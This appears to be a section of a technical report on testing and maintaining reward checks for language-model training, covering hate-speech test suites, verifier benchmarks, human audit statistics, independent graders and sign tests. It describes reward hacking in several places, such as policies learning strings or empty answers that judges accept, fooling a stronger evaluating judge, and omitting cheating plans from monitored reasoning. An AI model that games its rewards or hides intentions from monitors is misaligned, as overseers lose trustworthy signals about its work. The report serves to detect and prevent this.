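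The risk depends on what the grader scores. A policy can avoid a penalty for bad intentions by leaving them out of the text, but it must write a valid logical step to earn credit for one. Even then, the steps it writes may not be how it reached the answer. The case for hiding the reasoning from graders seems stronger for models that act through tools, because the monitor may be the only safeguard that can detect a plan before the model carries it out.

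If the reasoning is hidden, the grader must recognise cheating from the actions and the result alone. This may not remove all the pressure on the reasoning, either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on one can change the other, as Kim and Kumar found when they gave both parts of an output the same advantage. Developers could also bring the pressure back by discarding versions of a model until they get one whose reasoning doesn't mention cheating.

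### Laws and published frameworks

Existing rules mostly set requirements for models and let developers decide which parts of training are critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

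As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A reward check is hard to fit into this definition because it shapes the system without being part of what the customer receives. For general-purpose models, the Act also requires documentation of the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. Full documentation would describe the reward, but this is much less demanding than showing that the reward's components work.

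OpenAI's September guidelines come closer because they explicitly address graders, but they are voluntary. AISI is unlikely to introduce binding requirements for reward checks soon. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. It plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform technical standards.

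## Testing and maintaining a reward check

One test is not enough to justify relying on a reward check, because the texts it judges change during training. A team can test the check on prepared examples before a run, but it also needs to examine what the policy writes during the run and use a different measure to grade the finished model.

### Functional tests for toxicity classifiers

An F1 score summarises a classifier's results across many kinds of text. A functional test measures how often the classifier is right on one kind, such as threats or quoted slurs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests, written after interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen cover kinds of hate speech, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". The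 suite has 3,728 short English cases. The table shows some results for Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020.

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | hateful | 100% |
| Implicit insult | hateful | 85.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | harmless | 28.4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | harmless | 15.6% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | harmless | 3.8% |

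A policy trained against this score would lose reward for defending Muslims in those words.

Passing the suite is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A suite can also lose its value once developers train on similar cases. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a classifier that got 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones right, but it had been trained on examples that exploited much the same weaknesses as the tests. A team should therefore keep some tests private.

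*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 cases that native speakers had checked. They tested general language models instead of guard models. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 89.0 in Indonesian and 80.2 in Thai. Before further training, the models did worst on counterspeech and also struggled with negated hate. Perspective had failed on both in 2020.

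*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models using dialogues and written safety policies built from questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. The table gives F1 scores for four of these models, with averages over ten African languages in the last two columns.

| Guard model | All in English | Dialogue translated | Dialogue and policy translated |
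|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |

Some of the drop may come from the translations. Google Translate produced them, and native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. Qwen3Guard's low English score may also reflect its fixed categories, which differ from the benchmark's policies. Translating the policy hurt the largest guard's performance badly but helped Qwen3Guard's, so a team has to test the exact combination of guard and policy language it will use. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a test set of about 29,000 prompts and outputs in 17 languages. It reports missed harm and false flags separately because a single score can hide which one got worse.

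Wording can change a guard model's verdict within a single language too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on texts and on paraphrases that kept the same meaning. Paraphrasing reversed 36% to 75% of confident unsafe verdicts, depending on the guard, but less than 1% of confident safe verdicts. Percentages such as 50.00 and 75.00 suggest that few texts were in the unsafe group, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, a policy produces many wordings of the same content during training, and unsafe content can earn reward if just one of them passes.

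### Benchmarks and corrupted answers for verifiers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions with answer keys, each paired with one right and one wrong response from a language model. At least two people labelled every response. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two.

Because half of the responses in the first set are right, its accuracy figures convert directly into Youden's index. Accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so

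J = 2 × accuracy − 1

| Verifier | VerifyBench accuracy | J | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (a rule) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 0.86 | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 0.92 | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 0 | 70.9% |

The last row, calculated from the share of wrong responses in each set, shows that GPT-4o's 72.6% on the harder set is barely better than rejecting everything. Results also vary by type of answer, which the averages don't show. The rule-based checker math-verify has a J of 0.71 on numbers but only 0.03 on answers in words, where it would give a policy almost no signal.

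Newer verifiers score close to the maximum on the easier set. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports that a prompted language model scored 96.2% on it and 90.5% on the harder set. Such scores only roughly predict the results of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

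A team can also make its own test cases. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was provably wrong without manual labeling. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they judged. Test results from one configuration are therefore weak evidence of how the library will behave with other settings.

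The opposite test gives the checker deliberately corrupted answers, for example with a digit changed or a step deleted, and counts how many it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of such answers. It also rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its J was 0.59. A team that tested only corrupted answers would have missed those rejections and thought the model excellent.

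The corrupted set should include trivial answers as well as subtly wrong ones. When the whole response was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B as judge accepted 80.6% of responses on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Retraining a judge to reject strings it had wrongly accepted cut false acceptances in later training from an average of 655 per run to 42. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The corrupted set therefore needs new answers whenever the judge changes.

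For code, the policy can supply the wrong answers needed to test the check. Before training, Zhang's audit of 16 programs per problem, described earlier, ranked the problems in much the same order as the false rewards they later produced (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those false rewards. But they also cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running every new test on a program known to be correct catches that fault. One automatic repair loop with such a safeguard fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

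### Auditing accepted outputs during training

Once training starts, the most direct way to test the check is to have people read a random sample of the outputs it accepted. If they find no errors in n outputs, then by the rule of three, the error rate among accepted outputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share q of accepted outputs is bad, the chance that n random ones are all good is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. With 300 clean samples, the limit is 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%). A claim that the rate is under 0.01% would need 30,000 clean samples, so reading random outputs is a poor way to rule out rare but serious harms. Reading the most suspicious outputs finds more of these harms but gives no limit on the overall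 rate.

The limit applies to the share of accepted outputs that are bad. The share of bad outputs that the check accepts could still be high if the policy writes few bad ones. The limit also assumes that the samples are independent. If the 300 outputs come in groups of eight answers to the same prompt, and errors within a group have the 0.53 correlation reported earlier, they are equivalent to about 64 independent samples and the limit rises to 4.7%. Taking one output per prompt avoids this correlation.

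A small sample gives only a loose bound on a checker's error rate. Zhang notes that finding no false acceptances among four accepted programs is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%. When auditors do find errors, the rule of three no longer applies, and the interval is wider than people tend to expect. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used programs written by a language model to check proposed mathematical counterexamples. One of the researchers judged 177 of the policy's outputs by hand and found that two of the 101 accepted outputs were wrong and two of the 76 rejected ones were right. The observed error rate among accepted outputs was 2.0%, but by the standard exact method the true rate could be as high as 7%.

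Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only 80% of the errors, 300 apparently clean samples support a limit of 1.25%. Their judgements can also change during a review. Zhang's first set of reviewing rules classified 68.8% of the false acceptances as real bugs, but that share fell to the 47.6% given earlier as the review exposed more faults in the tests.

These limits apply to the policy that wrote the samples, and they stop being valid as training changes it. An audit of 300 accepted outputs will usually miss a phrase that fools the check and appears in one in 1,000 of them, but that phrase may later appear in most outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. An audit every 500 steps would have missed the whole process. Audits therefore need to be frequent enough to catch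 a change while the team can still return to an earlier version of the policy.

Repeating the audits makes it more likely that at least one gives a wrong limit. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so over 20 audits the chance of at least one error can reach 64%. To keep that chance at 5% across all 20, each audit needs about 600 clean samples instead of 300 to support "under 1%". At a minute per output and HateCheck's pay rate of £16 an hour, 600 samples cost £160 per audit, or £3,200 for all 20. Checking long proofs or programs would cost far more. A language model could do some of the reading, and Gupta and Joshi cite an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment without seeing the judge's verdicts. Occasionally using a true verifier, as discussed earlier, is an alternative where one exists.

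### Grading with an independent instrument

If the grader that supplied the reward is also used to evaluate the trained policy, it will miss the errors the policy learned from it. Hartmann and colleagues' survey of 241 Perspective papers describes a longer version of this loop. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data for new classifiers, to filter language models' training text, and to grade the resulting models and classifiers.

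Suppose a toxicity filter wrongly flags harmless text about gay people. Filtering removes that text, so the language model learns to write less of it. The same filter then gives the model a good score, partly because the model writes less of the text it would flag. A classifier trained on the filter's labels repeats the error and also scores well, because the test labels contain the same error, so neither score can reveal it.

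Two different graders may not be independent of each other. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to repeat the errors in its labels. Classifiers that share only a labelling policy can make different mistakes, but none will score a harm that the policy leaves out.

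A team can measure how often the reward filter and the grader miss the same texts by running both on texts that people have labelled toxic. If the grader misses 60% of the texts that the filter missed, it will catch only about 40% of the toxic text that the model still produces after training against the filter, even if the grader's recall on the whole set is 90%. Strong models seem to share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges contain about as much information as two independent votes.

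A biased grader can still provide useful evidence. Zhang used the larger test set to reward one group of models during training, then to grade both groups. This should have favoured the group trained on it, so that group's very small lead strengthens the conclusion that the weaker tests did little harm.

Even a separate grader can fail. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. The best protection is still to have people label a sample of final outputs, which Hartmann and colleagues recommend wherever possible.

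### Versions, signs and time-outs

A frozen check can still change if the software around it does. A team should therefore keep the version of the model or library fixed, along with its settings, the threshold and, for a guard model, the policy prompt. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation service offers an alias for its latest model, so the model behind the alias may change, as Perspective's did. Zhang used the same version of the test software throughout. If a team stores each output with its score and the version of the check that produced the score, it can rescore old outputs after an update and separate changes in the model being trained from changes in the check. If privacy rules out keeping the text, the team can still make some comparisons using identifiers and scores.

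Updates to a reward check need testing, because fixing one problem can cause another. When Ng and colleagues trained the model Gemma on labelled hate speech, its F1 score rose by 11.7 points in Singlish but fell by 12.0 in Mandarin. AutoVerifier, a system that automatically revises a verifier, replays earlier cases before it adopts a change. With all its safeguards on, it adopted 20 of 200 proposed changes and logged no replay errors. Without the full replay, it adopted 51 of 186 and logged 17 replay errors.

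A reversed sign, like the one at OpenAI in 2019, is easy to test for. For each reward component, an engineer prepares two outputs that differ in the property it scores, such as a valid and an invalid JSON object, then runs both through the complete training code and confirms that the good one gets the higher advantage. A single small update should then make the good output more probable relative to the bad one, which also tests the sign in the optimiser. Each component needs its own test because a reversed one can go unnoticed when its score is added to that of a correct one. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria in a rubric cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out did much less harm.

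When a check times out, the software can score the output 0 or discard it. In a group of eight answers with two accepted, five rejected and one timed out, a score of 0 gives the timed-out answer an advantage of −0.58, the same as a rejected answer. If the software discards it, the accepted answers get +1.58, the rejected ones get −0.63, and the timed-out answer has no effect on the update.

Discarding responses whose check times out spares correct answers that are slow to check, but it also spares wrong ones. A program stuck in an endless loop escapes the penalty that other wrong programs get, so such programs may become more common. In a related case, Gupta and Joshi report that ignoring responses cut off at the length limit helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. A sensible compromise is to retry the check once with more time, discard the response if the check times out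 again, and stop the run if the share of time-outs climbs. Scoring a time-out as a pass would be the worst choice for a safety filter, because the policy could earn reward by making the filter time out.

### Costs and evidence

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suite | Scoring a few thousand texts; HateCheck took about 19,500 paid labels to build | Finds faults, but its effect on a trained policy is unknown |
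| Verifier benchmark | Scoring 3,000 responses | Predicts training results roughly |
| Sampling programs before training | 4,000 programs for 250 problems | Predicted false rewards in three model families |
| Retraining a judge on strings that fool it | Extra training and repeated searches | Prevented collapses in training, with one policy and judge |
| Repeated human audits | About 600 outputs each time | Recommended; effect on training unmeasured |
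| Independent grader | Another scoring pass, plus human labels | Recommended; exposed divergence in several experiments |
| Fixed versions and stored scores | Storage and record-keeping | Recommended |
| Sign test | Two outputs per component | Ordinary software practice, with no published trial in this setting |
| Discarding time-outs | Lost samples | Mixed results for responses cut off at a length limit |

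Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They recommend that developers measure false acceptance and false rejection rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and report them along with a measure of success that is independent of the reward.
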